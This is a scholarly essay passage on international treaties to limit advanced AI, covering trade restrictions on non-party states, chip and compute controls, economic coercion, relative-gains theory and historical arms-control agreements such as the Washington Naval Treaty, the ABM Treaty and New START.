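The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and all but four states are now parties. It restricts trade with non-parties according to how dangerous a chemical is. Parties may not transfer the most dangerous group to non-parties, and since April 2000 they have also had to stop trading a second group with them. For a third group, which industry uses in bulk, the buyer must certify that it will not use the chemicals for weapons.

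The convention also shows how such rules can influence a great power. American chemical companies expected to lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied for ratification. The Senate gave its consent five days before the convention took effect. Many senators had other reasons for voting yes, and the United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the trade rules encouraged it to do something it mostly wanted to do already.

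For climate change there is only a simulation, the model of "climate clubs" that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2015. He divided the world into 15 regions and let each decide whether to join a club whose members would keep an agreed minimum price on carbon. Members would charge the same tariff on all imports from outsiders, whatever their carbon content, and Nordhaus tried rates from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs hardly cut emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff left some outside.

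This result resembles the finding by Downs and colleagues that deeper treaties need heavier punishment. It also assumes that the rules of world trade would be amended, as Nordhaus proposed, to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. A country strong enough to retaliate anyway would change the results considerably.

### Certified states and controlled chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying conditional trade to AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states rather than companies. A state would qualify if its laws met the standards and its regulators could enforce them. The standards might require licenses for large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and large data centers.

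Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and would refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs to one. In a stronger version, each state would have to write these refusals into its own law to be certified. Governments normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an outsider, but here a government that failed to punish would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would therefore go ahead unless states acted together to stop it. The drawback is that if a key market left, others might follow in a cascade.

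Trager and colleagues borrow the idea largely from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not. China accepts foreign flight crew licenses only if they meet the same standards. Neither government seems to regard this as a threat to its sovereignty. But both want to prevent air accidents, and neither would gain a strategic advantage by tolerating more of them.

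The scheme would leave most authority with national governments, because domestic regulators would inspect the laboratories and the international body would judge the regulators. A party would give up less authority than under the Ceiling Treaty's inspectorate and expose fewer commercial secrets to foreigners. However, the proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence use. A certified state could therefore run its most dangerous project inside its defense ministry, which is the danger raised in the security version of the sovereignty objection.

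Later proposals concentrate on chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The parties would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number. Later they would track each chip from owner to owner, with random audits, and build security features into the hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also control exports of chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and would add sanctions and visa bans if a state continued to pursue superintelligence.

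Barrett has come to favor such narrow agreements for climate change. In *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures*, Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024) recommend a separate deal for each industry, with access to trade tied to that deal's obligations. A chip agreement would fit that pattern, since only the chip industry would have to monitor its customers.

### What a ban can keep out

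Chips are the easiest part of AI to withhold. Belfield notes that many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of states that coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A state outside the regime can smuggle some chips, but a frontier data center needs a great many, along with replacements.

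Cloud access is easier to withdraw than chips, because a provider can close an account in minutes, but nobody can recall a chip after delivery. The provider has to know who the customer is, though, and a developer in a non-party state could hide behind a shell company in a party state. Large jobs are harder to disguise, because few customers rent thousands of chips for months.

The import half of the scheme faces the problem that defeated the ban on products made with CFCs. A drug or an engine part designed with the help of an uncertified AI looks the same as one designed without it. Trager and colleagues hope that producers can document their supply chains, but they acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A rule limited to AI services would be easier to enforce and would cost outside states less income.

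Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are even harder to control. They fit on a few hard drives, and no government can recall them once a developer has published them. Parties could forbid their own companies to publish weights or send them to non-parties. That would help with future systems, but a single successful theft would be enough for a non-party to obtain a system's weights.

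Algorithmic ideas are the hardest thing to keep from states that stay out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year. If that continued for four years, an outsider with 100 chips could do what would take 8,100 today. A chip ban on that state would therefore lose much of its effect within a few years, unless the parties also restricted research. Scher and colleagues want them to do so, though this would limit scientific freedom much more than a chip ban. Even then, researchers in non-parties could keep making their own discoveries.

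A few years' delay may be enough to make staying out pointless for a state with no chip industry. But a state that can build its own may respond by doing so, and will then be harder to exclude the next time. The ozone negotiators had less reason to worry about this, because the customers of a country that learned to make CFCs were about to stop buying them.

### Consent under economic pressure

A government that signs to avoid losing its chip supply has consented, but so has a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection. Those who argue from the *Wimbledon* case that a state exercises its sovereignty by binding itself need some way to distinguish the two.

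Treaty law treats force and economic pressure differently. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. At the conference that drafted the convention, 19 states proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Other governments, mostly Western, feared that this would put far too many treaties in doubt. The sponsors withdrew their amendment in return for a separate declaration that condemned economic coercion but did not make treaties void. So although a treaty imposed as Versailles was might be void today, one that a state signed to keep its chip supply would be valid.

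That settles the legal question but not the moral one. Philosophers of coercion such as Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer use a baseline to distinguish threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing would leave you at the baseline, since the proposer then only withholds a benefit. The classification therefore depends largely on whether the baseline is what you would normally have had or what you are entitled to have.

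Three imaginary non-parties show the difference:

- State C has never been able to buy advanced chips. The parties will sell them if it accepts the limit. This is an offer on either baseline.
- State D has bought chips freely for years, and the parties will stop selling unless it joins. Compared with what it normally has, this is a threat. Compared with what it is entitled to, the answer depends on whether anyone owes it chips.
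- State E imports most of its grain, and the parties will cut off the grain unless it joins. This is a threat on either baseline, at least if people cannot rightly be starved into a treaty.

State D is the most likely case. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on an American trade embargo against Nicaragua. It held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it chooses, unless it has promised to continue. The United States had made such a promise in a 1956 treaty, so the Court found the embargo unlawful. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have made similar promises to one another. WTO rules allow exceptions for measures that protect life or health and for essential security, and Trager and colleagues argue that controls on AI goods would qualify.

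There is also a moral reason to think that nobody owes D chips. D would use them to run a risk that falls partly on the people who sell them, and a supplier may refuse to provide the means of endangering itself. This reason covers chips and cloud access but not a general tariff like the one Nordhaus modelled, which would penalize D's farmers and shoemakers for what its laboratories do. A treaty that relied on such a tariff would be more powerful but harder to describe as withholding a benefit.

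The baseline test doesn't capture one form of pressure. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a group of states can change the options of other states by going ahead without them. In the ten-state example, the last state had all its trade before the treaty existed. Once the other nine join, it loses 4 by joining or 9 by staying out. It joins willingly, given those options, but might have preferred that the treaty had never existed.

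In Krasner's classification, described earlier, an arrangement is a contract only if it leaves no state worse off. For the last state, the Ceiling Treaty would be a contract if the lower risk of catastrophe is worth at least 4 to it. If its government thinks the danger is imaginary, then by its own estimate it has been coerced, even though nobody used force or broke a promise. The dispute about sovereignty therefore depends on the dispute about risk, because the size of the danger determines whether the state is actually worse off.

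Procedure can reduce this problem but not remove it. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely to punish it for refusing, and warns that blunt restrictions in support of an unfair treaty may only start a trade war. The parties could answer Barrett's question better if they had invited the outsider to the negotiations, and if they penalized members that cheat as heavily as states that never joined.

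### Shrimp and airlines

The WTO's judges dealt with several of these questions in a dispute about shrimp. Shrimp nets without a device that lets sea turtles escape drown them. Starting in May 1991, a 1989 US law banned shrimp imports from countries that the State Department had not certified as protecting turtles adequately. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a measure of this kind could qualify under the exception for conserving natural resources, but it rejected the way the United States had applied the law. American officials had in effect required other countries to copy the American program, without asking whether another method would work as well in their waters. They had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained. They had allowed some countries three years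 to adapt and others only four months.

The United States then agreed to certify any program that was comparably effective and opened talks with governments around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the law again and lost in October 2001. The judges held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement, since otherwise any one country could have blocked the measure by refusing to agree.

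The rulings suggest that a scheme for certifying AI regulation would have to accept different national methods that achieve the same level of safety, and that its founders would have to make the same offer to every state before excluding any. Lay adds that restrictions under a multilateral agreement are less open to challenge than those one country imposes on its own. But the WTO has not had a working appeals court since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A state that objected to an AI trade ban might therefore have to respond with a ban of its own.

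In the shrimp case, a very large market put pressure on smaller ones. In a European dispute about ten years later, the target was as strong as the market applying the pressure. From January 2012, the European Union required every airline using its airports to hold emission permits for the whole of each flight, including the part over other countries and the high seas. The charge was a few euros or less for most passengers. Flights arriving from a country with equivalent measures could be exempt.

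The United States and China both called the EU's charge on flights a violation of their sovereignty. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without official permission, and it held up orders for Airbus aircraft worth billions of dollars. That November the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents. Two weeks later President Obama signed a law allowing the US government to forbid American airlines to comply. The EU described the suspension as a one-year pause to let the UN's aviation agency produce a global scheme, and afterwards extended it several times. It kept the charge for flights within Europe.

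The European Court of Justice had upheld the EU's charge on airline emissions in December 2011, so EU law allowed it. The United States and China objected to another government setting the terms for their companies; the cost to airlines was too small to explain so much resistance. Both countries could retaliate against industries that mattered more to Europe than the charge did. They would presumably object more strongly to a limit on their AI laboratories. Europe's pressure did contribute to a global agreement on aviation emissions in 2016, though its terms were weaker than those of the EU charge.

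### A treaty without Washington or Beijing

In the ten-state example, suppose that one state, A, is much larger than the rest and that its trade is worth 6 to each of them. A stays out and cuts off trade with any state that joins. Eight of the nine smaller states have joined, and the ninth is deciding. Staying out would cost it 8 in lost trade with the members. Joining would cost it 10, with 4 for the limit and 6 for the loss of A's market, so it stays out. The eight members also have reason to leave. While A is outside and willing to retaliate, the treaty has no tipping point, because no number of smaller members is enough to make joining worthwhile for the others.

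Large states can also obtain exceptions. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, recommends non-party trade clauses as a way to broaden American participation in climate agreements. The paper looks for lessons in existing treaties, including the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which forbids its parties to trade waste with non-parties. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and other rich countries under separate agreements, which the convention permits if they protect the environment well enough.

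Great powers do sometimes give way to the threat of tariffs. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and WTO judges ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, to begin less than a year before a presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett cites this as an example of a treaty that works, because the United States never considered leaving the WTO. But the United States already belonged to a regime it valued, and it was giving up only some protection for one industry.

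When a leading state stays out, other states may also demand weaker terms. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous accounting for their forests before ratifying. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, the members could likewise demand a higher ceiling, and they would have a stronger reason, because their rival's laboratories would still be running.

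The treaty's members would also lack the supplies that make exclusion work. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the US government already uses export controls to keep many of them from China. If the United States stayed out, members could hardly deny chips to American laboratories, although the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could in principle withhold machines and manufacturing that the American chip companies need. If China stayed out, members would face a country that is building its own chip industry and that restricted exports of rare earth metals in 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States.

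Trade measures are much more promising against other states than against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by those two countries to bring in nearly every other state, which seems plausible given who makes the chips. A middle-sized country could not replace both suppliers at once, and it would gain little from holding out with a few thousand aging chips. But the two leading states would first have to accept the limit themselves, and neither could force the other to join by threatening exclusion without risking at least as much harm to its own economy.

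## Relative gains and how past rivals dealt with them

The United States and China might both be safer under a shared limit on AI risk, but either might still refuse it because the other would gain more. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains. Realists, who think states must guard their own survival because no world government will do it for them, believe this problem prevents many agreements that would benefit every party. Kenneth Waltz argued in a 1979 book, quoted in Open University course material, that even large gains for both sides will not make them cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

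Joseph Grieco used this point against Keohane and other writers of the 1980s, who treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that they had misunderstood the realists. Even a state certain that its partner would keep every promise might stay out, because the partner could later turn its gains into military force. If a trade deal earns state A one billion dollars and state B three billion, B can spend the extra two billion on warships.

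### Weighing a rival's gains

A simple way to write down the fear is to let a state value each outcome at

own payoff − *r* × rival's payoff.

The weight *r* measures how much the state minds its rival's gains. At *r* = 0 the state ignores them, and at *r* = 1 it minds them as much as equal losses of its own.

The payoffs below come from Gan's model of a two-country AI pause, which the next section covers. They form a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one, but their sizes matter here, as well as their order.

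| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Value to A | Value at *r* = 0.5 | Value at *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 − 2.5*r* | 1.25 | 0 |
| A advances alone | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 − 0.6*r* | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 − *r* | 0.5 | 0 |
| A restrains alone | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 − 3.2*r* | −1.0 | −2.6 |

A's gain from cooperating is the value of joint restraint minus the value of a race, or 1.5(1 − *r*). A's temptation to defect is the value of advancing alone minus the value of joint restraint, or 0.7 + 1.9*r*. As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the gain falls from 1.5 to 0 and the temptation rises from 0.7 to 2.6. At *r* = 1, neither state has any reason to sign, although the treaty would make each 1.5 better off.

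In this example the treaty benefits both sides equally, so an even split does not remove the problem. Concern for rank also makes cheating more attractive, because the side that cheats values the other side's loss as well as its own gain.

States moderately concerned with rank can still sustain a treaty if the punishment for cheating is heavy enough. In the simplified model of Downs and colleagues described earlier, a two-period suspension deters cheating only if the temptation is no more than about 1.85 times the gain from cooperating. With these payoffs, a two-period suspension works until *r* reaches about 0.44, and a permanent suspension works until about 0.91.

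Grieco's own formula takes a state's gain and subtracts *k* times the gap between the partner's gain and its own. This ranks deals exactly as the formula above does when *r* equals *k*/(1 + *k*), so a *k* of 1 corresponds to an *r* of 0.5. Because *r* stays below 1 however large *k* becomes, an equal gain to both sides always has some value under Grieco's formula.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that Grieco's formula is milder than his prose. Grieco wrote that a state will decline or leave an arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more. Lieshout imagines a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to its partner. With *k* at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts a deal that it should refuse according to the prose. Lieshout concludes that the formula represents realism poorly, but it seems at least as likely that the prose overstates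 the case.

Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal, matters more for AI. A state facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance that saves it, even if its ally gains far more. But at *r* = 1, a government would be indifferent between both countries flourishing equally and both lying in ruins, because the gap between the countries is zero either way. Grieco derives the concern for rank from the wish to survive, so that concern should presumably give way when survival depends on the deal. A government that doubts the danger from AI has no such reason to set rank aside.

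### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that the fear of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less as the number of competitors grows.

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and a deal is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If A and B are the only states, A values the deal at 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −0.5, and refuses. If there are five states and A spreads the same weight evenly over its four rivals, each gets 0.125, so A values the deal at 1 − 0.125 × 3, or 0.625, and accepts. Refusing would also be risky, because B could offer the same terms to C. A would then gain nothing while B and C gained 4 between them, an outcome A values at −0.5.

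The result depends on how A spreads its concern. If A worries almost entirely about B, with a weight of 0.44 on B and 0.02 on each of the others, it values the deal at −0.32 and refuses, just as it would in a two-state world. Washington and Beijing regard each other in roughly this way on AI. Snidal allows that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states matter most.

Grieco was not convinced even about the case of many states. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he objects that Snidal uses his assumptions to avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answers with a further proof that does not rely on them. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that adding a third state can lead to war in a model where two fully informed states that can keep their promises would always find a bargain better than war.

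Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government fears its own AI so much that advancing alone is worth only 1.8 to it instead of 3.2. The temptation to defect becomes −0.7 + 1.9*r*, which stays negative until *r* reaches about 0.37. Each state will keep the treaty below that level as long as it expects the other to. Above it, concern for rank alone creates a prisoner's dilemma, even though both governments fear the technology.

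### When force is cheap

The formula treats *r* as a fixed attitude, but a state may care about its rival's gains in some circumstances and not in others. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) explains this concern by the constraints states face rather than by their preferences. The most important constraint in his argument is how much a state would lose by using force. A rival's gain is dangerous when the losses from war would be small enough to make war a real option, but a state can ignore the gap when those losses would exceed anything that could be won.

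Suppose that B could take territory worth 10 from A by winning a war, but would lose 4 by fighting, whether or not it won. B's chance of winning is 30 percent, so its expected prize is only 3 and it stays at peace. A deal would give A 1 and B 3. If B spent the difference on arms, its chance of winning would rise to 60 percent and its expected prize to 6. B would then attack or, more likely, threaten to attack to make A give something up. A should therefore refuse the deal, even though it cares only about its own payoff. If B would instead lose 20 by fighting, it would not attack in either case, and A could safely accept.

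Arms control has a similar limit. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), two states can reduce their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows, because deeper cuts could make an attack worth trying.

Powell's argument is fairly encouraging about ordinary dealings between two nuclear powers. War between the United States and China could destroy both, so neither should have to refuse a profitable trade deal for fear of what the other will buy with the proceeds. Advanced AI could change this if it let one side find the other's submarines or disable its missiles before launch. A government that expects such a breakthrough has reason to watch its rival's AI program much more closely than its exports. On this view, a limit that ruled out the breakthrough would also make the rival's other gains less frightening.

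### Haggling over the terms

Two states that both want a deal can still fail to agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at cooperation begins with this problem, and that enforcement comes only afterwards. Many possible treaties would be better for both sides than none, but the two sides rank them differently, so each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way.

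To see how long agreement may take, suppose that cooperation would produce benefits worth 1 a year and that two parties, A and B, are considering two treaties. One splits the benefits 60–40 in A's favor, and the other 60–40 in B's. Until they agree, each loses 0.1 a year to the race.

1. Winning the argument is worth an extra 0.2 a year. If a government discounts the future at 5 percent a year, that is worth 4 today.
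2. A year's delay costs it 0.5, made up of the 0.4 it could have had by giving way and the 0.1 cost of the race.
3. Holding out is just worthwhile if the rival is likely to give way at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5 percent a year.
4. In equilibrium each side gives way at that rate, so one or the other does so at a rate of 25 percent a year, and the stalemate lasts four years on average.

If both governments discounted the future at 20 percent, the prize would be worth only 1 and the average stalemate would last one year. Patience therefore makes a treaty easier to enforce, because each side cares about the later benefits it would lose by cheating, but harder to reach, because a lasting advantage is worth waiting for. Fearon notes the paradox that states may find it harder to agree on a regime's rules the stronger they expect the regime to be.

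He reads the early Cold War this way. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles thought this gave the United States great bargaining power, which it should not give up without getting much in return. He knew that the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire first. The Cold War lasted another 34 years. A government that expects to win the AI race reasons much as Dulles did.

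When many states negotiate, each is less likely to hold out because the others might settle without it. Fearon adds that this risk deters only states the agreement does not need. The United States and China are both essential to an AI treaty, so neither faces this pressure.

Fearon also separates bargaining from relative gains, two things people often confuse. Relative gains block a deal only if the states cannot promise not to exploit a future advantage and also cannot divide the benefits in a way that keeps their relative power unchanged. He complains that realists have seldom explained why such a division should be impossible.

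A side payment can make A accept the deal worth 1 to A and 3 to B, which A refuses at *r* = 0.5. If B pays A an amount *t*, A values the deal at (1 + *t*) − 0.5(3 − *t*), which is positive once *t* exceeds one-third. B's valuation also stays positive as long as *t* is below five-thirds. The values that the two sides put on any deal add up to (1 − *r*) times the total benefit, so for any *r* below 1 some payment would satisfy both. This assumes that they can trade strength for money at a known rate. If the deal leaves A unable to defend itself, no payment may be enough.

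### What inspectors see

Inspection can itself give one side a relative gain. An inspector who comes to count missiles may also learn where the air defenses are weak. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both sides could save money by doing so.

In their model, a deal requires monitoring that is good enough that the arming state would probably be caught if it cheated, but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. Suppose that A needs a 70 percent chance of detecting secret arming each year, but any inspection that gives it more than a 50 percent chance would expose B's defenses. No level of inspection meets both requirements, so there is no deal. If satellites alone gave A a 70 percent chance, the two could agree without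 admitting inspectors.

In the model, if inspection revealed only whether the other side was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a state that faced a breakout would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and both states would have saved the cost of arming in the meantime. For the security version of the sovereignty objection, this suggests that the danger lies less in the rival's speed than in what else close inspection would reveal.

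Iraq after 1991 is the starkest case. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and guarded him. But the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

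The superpowers had the same problem. Fearon recounts that when Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would not use test-ban inspections for spying, Khrushchev replied that you cannot stop a mouse from going for the cheese. In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, the United States proposed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The sensor is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because it made inspection less dangerous but still useful.

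AI is a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. A limit is harder to monitor safely when the restricted activity resembles civilian work and happens alongside other secrets, and a large data center may serve hospitals, advertisers and an intelligence agency at once. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a further dilemma with such technology, since states want to curb its military use without losing its civilian value. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), small satellites and AI can improve treaty monitoring, but they can also improve espionage and so make openness riskier.

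### Battleships in a fixed ratio

In 1922 the naval powers dealt with relative gains by setting their relative strength in a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. It also stopped nearly all construction of such ships for ten years. Each country could save a great deal of money without worrying that the others would use the pause to overtake it.

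Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of American strength. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as large as the defender's to win. With 70 percent, Japan would face an American fleet 1.43 times as large as its own, and with 60 percent, one 1.67 times as large. So ten percentage points seemed to decide whether Japan could defend itself.

Japan accepted 60 percent partly because Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, judged that it would fall further behind in an open race with a much richer country. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, which made an attack across the Pacific much harder. Japan made a similar promise about several of its own islands. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions, so the United States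 knew that the delegation would give way if pressed.

The treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of any new one. A state that caught a rival cheating would still have had years to respond. The powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. Britain resisted the necessary inspections because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

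Competition moved to the ships the ratio did not cover. The treaty limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, and the powers soon began building large ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave Japan a ratio closer to 70 percent overall. Japanese nationalists were still furious. One of them shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, and Hamaguchi died the following year.

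In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It claimed an equal right to the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. They refused, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A ratio reassures states that are content with their rank, but by then Japan, which had conquered Manchuria in 1931, was dissatisfied with its own.

Leaving did not improve Japan's position for long. Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, in 1937, but in 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70 percent. In 1941 Japan's naval staff estimated that its strength would fall from about 70 percent of American strength to about 30 percent by 1944. This looks like good evidence that the ratio had served Japan well. But the prospect of falling so far behind also gave Japan a reason to fight early, which is a danger the formula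 doesn't account for.

### Limits on missile defense

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defenses, the weapons most likely to make nuclear war seem winnable. Each superpower relied on its ability to retaliate after an attack. If one of them could have shot down the other's surviving missiles, it might have attacked without fear of retaliation, because it could have used force with little harm to itself, the condition Powell describes. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

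The negotiators had more trouble with the accompanying limits on offensive missiles. Satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem. As Fearon describes the talks, the hard questions were which missiles to count, what relative levels to allow, and how many missile defenses each side could have and where. The final agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, both on land (about 1,600 to 1,054) and on submarines. The agreement did not limit bombers or missiles with several warheads, and the United States was ahead in both.

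Many Americans looked only at the unequal numbers. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union, and later agreements set equal ceilings. Unequal limits can reflect the real balance better than equal ones, but they are much harder to defend at home.

Both sides could think they had come out ahead under the same treaty, although a realist would expect each to resist any treaty that helped the other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty's supporters advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. The American missile defense system had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. An American who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union could therefore support a treaty that restricted Soviet defenses more than any defenses Congress was likely to fund.

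The ABM Treaty lasted while each side feared what the other would build without it. By the time the United States left in June 2002, Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and Washington worried very little about Russian missile defenses. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two countries signed a new treaty on offensive warheads a month before the exit took effect.

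In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. He said they were a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. By then the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia was probably reacting less to those interceptors than to what might follow them. A state that trains a powerful AI system for defense should expect its rival to reason the same way.

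### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, set equal limits for both sides. From 2011 each could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers and make up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*).

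In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, Trump called it badly negotiated and asked for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. A few days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

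This left a conditional promise without inspections. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, and both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have. The promise may hold while neither side wants to spend the money, but it gives little reassurance to a side that suspects the other has already begun.

Equal numbers did not settle who had gained more. New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which greatly outnumber those of the United States, and it left American missile defenses almost unrestricted. Each side could therefore say that the count favored the other. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) claims that a century of arms control has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage, because Americans expect the other parties to keep their word.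 This is advocacy, and the naval treaty is evidence against it, since Japan's position worsened after the limits ended. But a president who wants the Senate to approve an AI treaty will have to answer people who believe this claim.

China is the other reason the United States wanted different terms. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had roughly 4,000 in their military stockpiles. American officials want China included in the next agreement, but China says the other two must first cut their arsenals much closer to its level. A ratio would keep China in third place, as the Washington Naval Treaty kept Japan.

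Equal limits for all three would not satisfy a government that feared facing the other two together. Suppose the United States and Russia each insisted on having at least as many warheads as the other two countries combined. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the American, Russian and Chinese totals, then *a* must be at least *b* + *c*, and *b* must be at least *a* + *c*. Adding the two conditions shows that *c* must be zero. A third power therefore makes parity harder to define, although Snidal's result suggests it should ease the fear. He assumes that a state spreads its concern over separate rivals, whereas American planners worry that two of them might act together.

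Despite these difficulties, arms control is possible even when relations are tense, according to an analysis of a range of past cases in War on the Rocks. It recommends preserving parity and symmetry. For AI, rivals would again face Keohane's difficulty of agreeing on what counts as equal, because computing power, the number of large training runs and the estimated risk would each favor a different side.

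### Paying for the difference

When one side gives up more under a treaty, the other can sometimes compensate it. The promise about Pacific bases compensated Japan, and the United States gave up little by making it because Congress was unwilling to pay for the bases at the time.

Money has worked when the state giving something up valued it less than the payment. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 metric tons of uranium from its nuclear weapons into reactor fuel, which the United States bought over the next twenty years for about $17 billion. Neither side lost any strength it cared about. Russia had more weapons uranium than it could use and badly needed the income, and the United States was glad to see the material turned into electricity.

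Ukraine's experience is less encouraging. In 1994 it agreed to send the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American aid, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had operational control of the warheads, so people disagree about how much protection it gave up. But it had used up the fuel long before Russia broke its assurance. Waltz and Grieco describe this sequence, in which a state accepts a worthwhile deal and later faces a stronger rival that no longer feels bound by it.

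A side payment from the United States to China would have to be something China could not easily buy elsewhere. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but they are also the main input to a frontier AI program, so supplying them could increase the strength that worries the United States. Access to markets, medicines or finished AI services would be safer to offer, though China would probably value them less.

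## A model of a two-country AI pause

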